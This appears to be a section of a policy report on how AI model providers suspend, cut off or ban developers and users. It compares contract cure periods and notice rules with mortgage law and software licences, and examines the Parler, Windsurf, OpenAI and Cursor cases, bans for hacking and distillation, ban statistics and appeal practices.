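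The US government gets better terms. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, approved a version of the OpenAI agreement that removes OpenAI's right to suspend the service for breach alone. OpenAI may still suspend the service if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, but only for as long as reasonably necessary. It must also keep performing the contract while a dispute is pending. This version also omits the clause that makes unpaid commitments fall due. A provider can evidently run its service under stricter limits on suspension, at least for a large customer it has reason to trust.

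Google comes closest to offering a chance to cure before suspension, though a short one. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, Google may suspend a customer that has not resolved a violation of its acceptable-use policy within 24 hours. A Google help page describes a warning email that explains the violation and how to fix it. According to another Google page, the company may suspend a customer without warning over an emergency security issue, and it usually answers appeals in two business days. But ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension and Termination* quotes a broader clause that lets Google suspend any customer in breach, so a developer cannot count on having the 24 hours.

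In September 2026 Google also widened its right to terminate. It may now terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured (ConductAtlas, 2026). The 30-day cure period still applies to breaches that can be cured. This distinction is sensible, since a cure period serves no purpose when a breach cannot be cured, but Google itself decides which breaches those are. Google's agreement for federal buyers gives the customer some protection, because Google undertakes to lift a suspension for prohibited use once the customer has resolved the cause, and normally to explain the reason for the suspension if asked.

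AWS may terminate immediately if its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses ends, so a developer who buys access to a model through AWS could lose it because of a dispute between AWS and the model's maker. AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues a major feature for everyone, but it can suspend an individual customer as soon as it sends notice. The customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension.

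Suppliers can also change these protections partway through a contract, which a mortgage lender can't do partway through a loan. Anthropic's changes generally take effect 30 days after it posts them, while AWS's can take effect as soon as they are posted. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists four revisions between January and June 2026. Most concerned addresses, tax or which Amazon company serves a country, but AWS could use the same power to shorten a cure period.

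### *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*

In January 2021, a federal court considered the conflict between a cure clause and a suspension clause in a dispute between Parler and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Parler, a lightly moderated social network that claimed 15 million accounts, had run on AWS since 2018. AWS's policy banned illegal, harmful or offensive content, and AWS claimed that it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts encouraging violence. Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence and blamed a surge in new users.

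On 6 January supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Three days later AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January, and Parler went offline that night. Parler sued the next morning and asked the court to order AWS to restore service while the case continued.

Parler relied on a clause in its contract with AWS that allowed termination for a material breach that "remains uncured for a period of 30 days" after notice. Parler said it had first heard that it was in material breach only hours before the cut-off. Judge Barbara Rothstein rejected the argument in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), because the next clause let AWS terminate immediately, without a cure period, whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS had that right whenever it determined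 that Parler was in breach, so it could skip the 30-day cure period for any breach it found.

AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, not terminated the contract. Rothstein found that the difference did not matter at that stage, because the contract allowed either step in the same circumstances. Parler had not denied breaching the contract, and the court concluded that its contract claim was unlikely to succeed.

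Rothstein also considered what would happen if AWS had to restore service. Parler said it was already working on a better moderation system, but the court reasoned that Parler would be back online before the system was ready and the violent posts would continue. Parler was asking for reinstatement before cure, which even a homeowner behind on a mortgage doesn't get. The 30 days it wanted would have had a similar effect, because the posts would have stayed online while it worked on the system, whereas a lender that waits 30 days for $6,000 faces no comparable harm.

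Parler said the cut-off threatened it with extinction. The district court made no finding on this, but it gave the claim less weight because Parler had admitted that damages could compensate for much of the harm. On the same reasoning, a court may refuse to restore a developer's access because damages are an adequate remedy. But AWS's current terms exclude liability for the unavailability of its services, so the developer could not recover most of those damages.

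The ruling was preliminary and did not dismiss Parler's claims. It also depended on the contract's wording, so it does not establish that a suspension clause always overrides a cure clause. A developer that denied the breach, or whose contract did not let the provider bypass the cure period, would have a stronger case than Parler had.

AWS has since narrowed its right to terminate immediately on the grounds that allow suspension. Under the June 2026 agreement, it can do so only if the customer cannot remedy the problem or has not done so within 30 days of the suspension. A company in Parler's position would still go offline at once, because the agreement still allows immediate suspension for material breach. But if the company could fix the problem, it would have 30 days to do so before AWS could terminate on those grounds. AWS could also end the contract without cause by giving 30 days'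 notice.

### Automatic reinstatement in GPL version 3

Some software licences restore the user's rights without a decision by the licensor. The best known is the Free Software Foundation's GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone copy, change and share a program on certain conditions. For example, a company that distributes the program in a product must make the human-readable source code available to its customers.

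Under section 8 of version 3 (2007), a company that copies or changes the software in violation of the licence automatically loses its rights. It can get them back in two ways:

- If the company stops all violations, its rights return provisionally at once. They become permanent if the copyright holder does not notify it of the violation within 60 days after it stops.
- If the copyright holder does notify the company, its rights return permanently if it cures the violation within 30 days of receiving the notice. This applies only to the first notice the company has ever received from that copyright holder.

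Suppose a company sells internet routers containing GPL software but does not provide the source code. It receives its first notice of the violation on 1 May and publishes the code on 20 May. This permanently restores its rights, and the copyright holder cannot withhold them out of distrust. If the company does the same thing again two years later, the copyright holder can end the company's licence permanently.

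Version 2 of the GPL, released in 1991, ended a violator's rights and contained no way to restore them. This was a serious problem for programs such as Linux, whose code belongs to thousands of contributors, because a company that made an honest mistake might in theory have needed forgiveness from each of them. In 2017 Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook promised to apply the cure terms of version 3 to much of their code under the older licence. As the copyright owners, they gave up some of their power to punish violators, presumably because they expected the certainty to encourage more businesses to use the software.

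Section 8 also lets customers who received copies of the software from the router company keep their licences if the company loses its own. But when a provider cuts off a developer's hosted access, the developer's customers usually lose the service too, even if they did nothing wrong.

The GPL's lenient reinstatement terms are workable because most violations are easy to repair and do little damage in the meantime. Once a distributor publishes the missing source code, its customers have what they are entitled to under the licence. Similar terms would suit an AI developer that has failed to display a required notice or has filed a report late. They would work badly for a developer whose product helps people write malware, since stopping later does not undo the attacks.

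### Termination of open-weight licences

Open-weight models resemble GPL software in that users hold their own copies, but their licences can be much stricter about breaches. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows the company to terminate the licence for any breach, however minor, after which the user must delete the model and stop using it. The termination clause contains no notice period, chance to cure or right to reinstatement. A user who sues Meta claiming that the model infringes the user's intellectual property loses the licence automatically on the day of filing.

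A Llama developer has fewer contractual rights than one who buys access from Anthropic, but its position is probably safer in practice because Meta cannot switch the model off. The developer can keep its product running while it disputes or fixes the breach, which amounts to an informal cure period. In its terms for the Gemma 3 models, Google reserves a right to restrict use remotely, but it has no obvious way to restrict a downloaded copy that runs offline. Other companies use licences with no termination clause. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence.

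### Remote shut-off under UCITA

Lawmakers considered remote shut-off of software long before hosted AI models existed. In 1990 the software company Logisticon, in a payment dispute with the cosmetics maker Revlon, used a telephone connection to disable the software that ran Revlon's warehouses. Revlon's main distribution centres stopped shipping for about three days. Lawyers call this kind of shut-off electronic self-help, because the licensor enforces its claim through the software without first going to court.

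The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which a national commission that drafts model state laws approved in 1999, tried to regulate how licensors remotely disable software. Section 816 allowed them to do so after cancelling a licence for breach, but only if the customer had separately agreed to a term permitting it. Before disabling the software, the licensor had to give a person chosen by the customer at least 15 days' notice, describe the claimed breach and name someone to contact about it.

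The 15 days gave the customer time to pay, negotiate or ask a court to intervene, although they were not formally a cure period. The act required courts to consider requests to intervene promptly. A customer harmed by a wrongful shut-off could in some circumstances recover its wider business losses even if the licence excluded them. These protections were far stronger than those in the model contracts above.

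Even with proper notice, a licensor could not disable the software if it had reason to know that this would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest affecting third parties. For instance, a supplier could not shut down a hospital's patient records over an unpaid bill. Public safety was a reason to stop the service in Parler's case, but under section 816 it was a reason to keep the software running. A rule for AI models would need to allow for both, since it might be dangerous to switch off a medical product built on a model or to leave some other product running.

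Critics thought section 816 still gave software companies too much power, and in 2002 the commission amended it to ban electronic self-help altogether. By then the act was unlikely to be widely adopted. Only Virginia and Maryland ever enacted it, both in 2000, and the amendment could change their statutes only if their legislatures adopted it. Several other states, including Iowa and North Carolina, passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that applied UCITA. The commission stopped promoting the act in 2003.

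Section 816 of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) would probably not have helped most AI developers, because it concerned software in the customer's possession. Section 814 covered access to another company's computer system. It let the supplier discontinue access after a material breach or whenever the contract allowed it, without the 15 days' notice or public-safety check that section 816 required. The same model could therefore fall under section 816 if it was installed on a developer's own machines, but would fall under section 814 if it was supplied through an API.

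## Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor: three developers cut off by a provider

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its supply of models to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, and in August it blocked OpenAI. A year later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, another coding tool. Of the three customers, only OpenAI was accused of breaking its contract. The providers acted against Windsurf and Cursor because of who was buying them, so a period to cure a breach would have been of little use to either company.

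### Windsurf

Windsurf bought capacity directly from Anthropic to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a "Thinking" version of 3.7. In early June 2025, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was cutting off nearly all of this capacity. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) from Cognition, the software company that Windsurf later joined. The statement gives Windsurf's side.

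Windsurf could also get some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough at such short notice to serve everyone. It removed built-in access to the three models for people on free plans and trials, and warned other users to expect some short-term shortages. Those who had lost access could still use the models by paying Anthropic directly and entering their Anthropic API key, a code that identifies the customer, into Windsurf. To steer people towards an alternative, Windsurf cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

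Shortly before the cut, news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed this was the main reason for the cut. Kaplan said it made little sense for Anthropic to supply its models to a direct competitor, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships.

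The shortage doesn't explain much by itself, though it may have been real. Anthropic kept serving Windsurf users who supplied their own keys, and those requests use Anthropic's computers too. Having to pay separately would have put some users off, so the cut probably freed some capacity. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep text and code generated by Claude from reaching OpenAI.

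Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had wanted to keep Claude among its recommended models. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of a breach, so Windsurf had nothing to cure. To remove Anthropic's main objection, it would have had to give up a sale worth billions of dollars.

The sale to OpenAI then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's executives and key staff, and the company merged with Cognition. On 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model they had previously needed their own keys to use. Free users still needed a key. The timing suggests that Anthropic relented because OpenAI was no longer the buyer, though Anthropic was also adding capacity.

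This return of access was much weaker than the reinstatement of a mortgage. Windsurf had no right to it and had not earned it by fixing anything, and users on free plans, who had no part in the sale, did not get their old access back.

Anthropic's standard terms now require 30 days' notice to end a contract without cause, but in Windsurf's case Anthropic seems to have cut the developer's capacity without ending the contract. A notice rule would therefore need to cover any large reduction in capacity as well as termination.

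### OpenAI

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, while they prepared to release GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer the service. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty called OpenAI's conduct a direct violation of these terms.

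OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relays reporting by WIRED. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and responses to requests involving self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's Hannah Wong defended this as standard industry practice for measuring progress and improving safety. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API.

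Whether OpenAI broke the terms depends on what it did with the test results. Anthropic accepts benchmarking, which means running the same tests on different models to compare them. But if OpenAI learned from a coding test that Claude handled some task better, and then changed GPT-5 to catch up, it used Claude to improve a competing product. The same test could serve both purposes, so Anthropic could not necessarily tell permitted from forbidden use by looking at the requests.

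Neither Crouse nor The Decoder mentions a warning to OpenAI before the cut-off, or a condition it could meet to regain full access. For a partial cure, OpenAI could simply have disconnected Claude from its internal tools within a day and run only tests that Anthropic had approved. That would have stopped further unapproved use, but OpenAI's engineers would have kept what they had already learned.

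An uninterrupted cure period would also have suited OpenAI. GPT-5 was due in August, so with 30 days to comply, OpenAI could have kept testing against Claude until GPT-5 was out, then stopped without losing its contract. A lender doesn't have this problem, because a borrower gains little by paying on the thirtieth day instead of the first. For a breach of this kind, a sensible rule would require the developer to stop the disputed use on the day it receives the notice and give it the rest of the period to prove that it has stopped.

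Anthropic said it would keep API access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse reports that this promise covered OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. The uncertainty matters because people outside both companies benefit when one finds a safety problem in the other's model. A provider that wants to preserve such tests could issue a separate API key for them, limited to an agreed purpose and volume.

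Otherwise the cut-off probably did little harm outside OpenAI. The company used Claude internally and had strong models of its own, so few people would have noticed a change in the products they used.

### Cursor

In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, agreed to buy the company that makes Cursor for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor for nearly four years under a custom contract with a change-of-control clause, which lets one company end a contract when the other changes owner.

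OpenAI used the clause two weeks later, on 28 August, when it told SpaceX that it intended to end the supply on 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

In the announcement, OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse Cursor of any breach. Its complaint was about the new owner. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation isn't illegal and many AI companies do it, but the leading ones often forbid it in their terms.

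OpenAI also said that its next model, Astra, required more care over who used it and how. Three weeks earlier, it had announced that it could not rule out Astra having reached "Critical", a level of cyberattack capability at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk answered the notice with "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Musk had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is hard to separate OpenAI's distrust of Cursor as a customer from its rivalry with Musk.

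Anthropic, which had a partnership with SpaceX, said within hours that it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. SpaceX could also offer its own Grok models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) argues that the cut-off would therefore harm Cursor less than it would have in June, before the sale was complete.

### Losing new models during the notice period

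OpenAI promised to keep its existing models running in Cursor until the shut-off date, but it would not supply new ones. This made the 76 days less useful than they appear. Programmers choose a tool like Cursor partly because it offers the best models soon after they come out. If a rival tool had Astra and Cursor didn't, some of Cursor's customers would have had a reason to leave well before 12 November.

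A homeowner can use the whole house during the cure period, but a developer who keeps access to current models and gets no new ones has a product that falls further behind with each release. A rule on notice would therefore have to specify whether the developer receives new models during the notice period.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for withholding new models. If SpaceX had used a few weeks of access to Astra to train a Grok model on Astra's outputs, OpenAI could not have reversed the loss by ending the contract. Existing models carried less of this risk because Cursor had already been able to collect their outputs for some time. A freeze on new models may be a fair compromise when the provider has reason to distrust the developer, but it should count as a partial suspension because the developer loses something from the first day.

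OpenAI acknowledged that programmers who used Cursor were the most affected. They could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. But a personal key would not have restored several of Cursor's most convenient features, which depend on model access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

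European customers had no clear statutory protection either. Since September 2025, EU rules have let customers of cloud services leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data with them within 30 days. The Next Web points out that these rules do nothing for a customer whose provider cuts them off. It is also unclear whether they cover access to AI models.

### The extension and the December agreement

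OpenAI extended Cursor's access past 12 November without announcing a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement with SpaceX to keep its models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, so Cursor's users also got the newer models that OpenAI had planned to withhold.

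In return, the agreement strengthens protections around how SpaceX and its customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Constantin reports that OpenAI also credited technical progress by both companies' teams. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

Some of that progress concerned distillation. A model like Astra reasons before it answers, and that reasoning would be valuable to anyone training a competing model. OpenAI now ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it and prevents its older, less protected models from reading it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attackers extracted the reasoning from earlier requests 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. 송 (2026) relays these figures, which are averages over six attacking models, in the Korean news outlet Wikitree. They don't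 cover training on a model's visible answers, so OpenAI still needed the contractual limits.

### Could a new owner cure a change of control?

Cursor could not have cured the stated ground for cancellation, because it could not undo its own sale and SpaceX could not change what Twitter and xAI had done years or months before. Home mortgages are similarly strict when the borrower sells the house without the lender's consent.

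Even so, the December agreement left the new owner in place. OpenAI feared misuse of its models' outputs, and the two companies found other ways to reduce that risk. A contract could turn this into something like a right to cure. It could list in advance the conditions a new owner must accept, such as a ban on training with the outputs, outside audits and separate storage of the data, and require the provider to continue access if the owner accepts them within the notice period.

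This idea has limits. Part of the solution was OpenAI's own engineering work, which SpaceX could not have done. A provider might also reasonably doubt promises from an owner with a history of breaking them. And SpaceX had money, lawyers and its own advanced models to bargain with. A startup that depended on OpenAI would have had much less, so Cursor's success does not suggest that smaller developers can expect the same.

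When a change-of-control clause takes effect also matters. OpenAI waited until SpaceX owned Cursor, whereas Anthropic acted on reports of a purchase that never took place. If Anthropic had been allowed to cut off Windsurf only after a completed sale to OpenAI, it would never have had grounds to do so, and Windsurf's free users would have kept their access. Anthropic could answer that a company about to join a rival is already helping that rival. Withholding new models until the outcome of the sale was clear would have addressed some of that concern with less harm to users.

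OpenAI had only a limited period after the sale in which to cancel. Such a limit means the developer doesn't have to worry about the clause for years afterwards. But it also encourages the provider to cancel before negotiating, because if it waits to see how the new owner behaves, it may lose the right to cancel over the sale. Letting the two companies extend the period by agreement would give them time to talk without a public cut-off date.

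### Notice as time to move

A homeowner who owes $6,000 and pays it on the last day of the cure period has a right to stay. Cursor had more than twice the usual 30 days, but nothing it did by 12 November would have obliged OpenAI to continue. The long notice gave Cursor time to move to other models, which is valuable but doesn't protect it in the way a right to keep its access would.

Windsurf's experience is the best evidence of how much that time helps. The company blamed its shortage partly on the short notice, since it had found some Claude capacity elsewhere and was looking for more. With two and a half months' notice, it might also have kept the models available to free users.

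The same is true of a developer's customers. Suppose a software company has 50 programmers who use OpenAI's models through Cursor. In 76 days, it could try Claude and Gemini on its usual work, rewrite instructions that suit only one model, check the new supplier's privacy terms and move one team at a time. With less than a week, it would have to move everyone to a model it had barely tested.

Advance notice helps a developer only if it can switch to another suitable model. Coding companies can choose among several strong models, though programmers may still prefer one of them. A developer that relies on something only one provider offers would still lose its product, but later, much as longer cure periods in Massachusetts postponed foreclosure for borrowers who could not find the money. Notice also does not repay what a dependent business has spent on building around its supplier, an investment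 that franchise law protects more directly.

Notice can also provide time to negotiate. OpenAI originally gave 76 days' notice, but the agreement over Cursor came 96 days after the announcement. Cursor's users would have lost access to OpenAI's models for the 20 days in between if OpenAI had not chosen to extend the deadline.

Because of the extension, companies that had taken the November date seriously and paid to move their programmers to another model had spent the money unnecessarily, while those that had ignored the warning were no worse off. Customers also had no new date to plan around until the agreement in December. A provider that extends a deadline could avoid this by setting a new date each time, with enough notice for customers to finish moving.

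## Accounts banned for dangerous use

Notice gave Cursor's customers time to move to other models. Someone using a model to break into computers could use weeks of notice to finish the attack, so providers often give no warning before banning accounts they consider dangerous. They sometimes ban the wrong customers, who then have to argue their case after losing service.

### Two hacking campaigns

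In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. While it investigated the extent of the operation over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

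Some of the group's accounts may therefore have kept working for days after Anthropic first noticed the operation, because Anthropic had not yet found them. The bans could prevent further break-ins but not undo those that had already succeeded.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminal hackers who did more visible damage. They were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

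In one attack, hackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and a 30-day cure period is about 240 times that long.

Anthropic banned accounts linked to the hackers and contacted victims and the authorities. It did not publish when it first noticed the hackers or how long it investigated. The hackers used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks, which is the best indication of the delay. In that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a nonprofit they had already breached.

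The key belonged to a legitimate customer. Anthropic points out that an attack made with a stolen key looks like the work of the key's owner. Another attacker in the same report, a political hacker, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A developer whose key is stolen may not know that anything is wrong, but can fix the problem within hours by cancelling the key and creating a new one. The provider should immediately block the stolen key and tell the developer, but it has little reason to ban the developer's whole account.

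### Why advance notice can help an abuser

Anthropic's dispute with three Chinese AI companies illustrates what a deliberate abuser could do with a warning. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 false accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, the practice that later made OpenAI wary of SpaceX. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

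With notice, a company could collect more answers before losing access, and Anthropic could not take them back. MiniMax reacted quickly when a new Claude model came out during the campaign, redirecting nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic described a much larger campaign by Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. That is about 1.6 million a day if Alibaba was active throughout those months. Thirty more days at that rate would have yielded about 49 million exchanges, roughly three times the February total for the other three companies combined.

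An abuser could also use the notice period to prepare new accounts. Many of the false accounts belonged to networks that resell access to AI models. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, the network replaced it. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

An abuser who is banned without notice still learns from the ban that the provider has detected something. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts at once. This makes it harder for the organisation to switch accounts, but the abuse may continue while Anthropic investigates.

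Notice can also give a customer time to destroy evidence. The customer can't delete the provider's records of its requests, but it can wipe its own servers, move stolen files and delete messages before the police ask for them. A detailed notice could also help it avoid detection next time. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If Anthropic had explained this during the campaign, DeepSeek could have changed both.

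Anthropic later published these clues itself, so it evidently saw less need for secrecy once it had acted. The risk of tipping off an abuser is a good reason to delay an explanation until after the ban, but a weaker reason never to give one.

The accusations rest mainly on Anthropic's analysis, although Anthropic reports that other companies corroborated some of it. The three companies accused in February do not appear to have responded publicly to the figures. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. This supports part of Anthropic's account, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. The false accounts are easier to judge because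 Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and its terms forbid customers to get around that restriction.

A provider can sometimes test a suspicion without revealing much about its investigation. If Anthropic suspects that a customer is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require the customer to prove its identity, and it bans customers who fail. Most honest businesses can do this easily, but someone with thousands of false accounts would need thousands of convincing identities. The check works somewhat like a short cure period, though criminals can get around it. One group in Anthropic's report had used automation to get through identity checks on other companies' websites.

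### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes its numbers of bans, appeals and successful appeals. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, the latter according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's data.

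| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The last column doesn't show what share of bans were wrong, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. People who ran false accounts had little reason to appeal, since they could open more. Some honest users probably gave up or never saw the email. If the other bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes in those six months. If only the overturned bans were wrong, it made 42,000. The published figures aren't enough to tell which estimate is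 closer.

Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so a wrongful ban that it wrongly upholds looks the same in the data as a correct ban. An overturned ban may still have been right when it was imposed, for example if Anthropic blocked a hacked account and restored it after the owner secured it. Some appeals also concern bans from an earlier six-month period, so the columns cover partly different accounts.

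The jump from about 3% to over 10% is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or it may have got better at correcting them. The figures also count a student's free account and a company's main account equally, although the company could lose far more.

Hacking probably accounts for a very small share of the bans. Anthropic based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone. The study may have left out many relevant accounts, but the difference is still very large. Immediate bans may also be sensible for many other accounts, such as those with stolen payment details, but the danger of an attack in progress can't justify every immediate ban.

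### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended an undisclosed number of accounts by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that an unspecified issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". The monitoring service Pingoru kept a time-stamped copy of the updates in *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and announced the mistake just under two hours later. At 16:09 it said all services had recovered, but at 21:19 it was still finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began investigating. The problem also affected Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

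OpenAI had to repair subscriptions and credits as well as restore access. This is a practical reason to define reinstatement broadly, because a customer that can log in again but has lost credit it paid for is still worse off than before.

Most affected users apparently got their accounts back without having to prove anything, because OpenAI could trace the suspensions to a common cause. People who could not show that their ban was part of the same mistake had more trouble getting reinstated. On OpenAI's forum, in *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reported receiving a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of an appeal. OpenAI's support team confirmed that the company had wrongly deactivated some accounts and suggested a second appeal, but rvarella could not submit one. The team later replied that a review had not changed the outcome and that it could not share more information.

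OpenAI's replies are on the public forum, but only rvarella claims that there was no wrongdoing. OpenAI may have banned the account for a real violation on the same day. Because OpenAI gave no specific reason, rvarella could not answer the accusation, and nobody else could judge who was right.

A student made a similar complaint in another forum post, *Account Suspension Appeal*. The student reported being banned at 17:53 UTC on 5 June and was still waiting for an answer days later. If that time is right, OpenAI had already declared its services recovered, so either the mistaken suspensions had not entirely stopped or this was a separate case.

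### Complaints in October and November 2026

In October several people reported that OpenAI had banned them for reverse engineering. The best-documented case is that of a security researcher who uses the name log4j. According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI closed log4j's account for "Cyber Abuse" on 23 October, two days after the researcher posted about analysing the software of their own Samsung television. The closure also cut off about $500 in credit.

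Eleven days later, log4j published an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it. Other cases are less certain. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first user reports to 12 October and says that on 26 October an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid, because a television's owner and a criminal may ask a model to examine the same code. Even text about hacking can look suspicious. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter guessed that the ban came from pasting in the CVs of security specialists, who test companies' defences by attacking them. A short exchange with a person at OpenAI might have settled the matter, and a legitimate recruiter could have agreed to stop uploading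 such CVs.

Wrongful bans may also reduce safety. Some people who study their own devices have moved to open-weight models, which no provider can monitor, and *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes these models as the future of this work. Criminals can switch too, but a provider gains nothing by encouraging honest researchers to do the same.

A larger wave of complaints began on 7 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the complaints as unverified. Users reported losing free API accounts, shared team accounts and Pro subscriptions that cost $200 a month. Most said they had received no email beforehand, and some had lost access to years of saved chats.

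OpenAI's support team told users to appeal through the usual form, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026). By 8 November the company had not announced a cause or said how many accounts it had banned. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that users suspected a crackdown on people who resold API credit or shared accounts. New rules due to take effect on 20 November would also require businesses that pass on access to OpenAI's models to get its approval. The crackdown theory is plausible, but the timing does not prove it, and we can't tell from the complaints how many of the bans were mistakes.

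### How appeals work

A customer who appeals may not know what conduct to address. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user reproduced an email in which OpenAI cited only activity "not permitted under our policies" and closed the account immediately. The "Cyber Abuse" label in the October cases was more informative but did not identify the requests at issue. A US home lender, by contrast, must tell the borrower exactly what the default is and how to cure it.

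OpenAI asks customers to appeal through a link in the ban email or an online form, and to include any relevant context about how they used the service. It promises to respond "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline. Response times seem to vary widely. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reports that some users in November claimed OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. In contrast, log4j waited 11 days for access. A rejection within minutes would suggest that no person looked at the case, though the users could not be sure.

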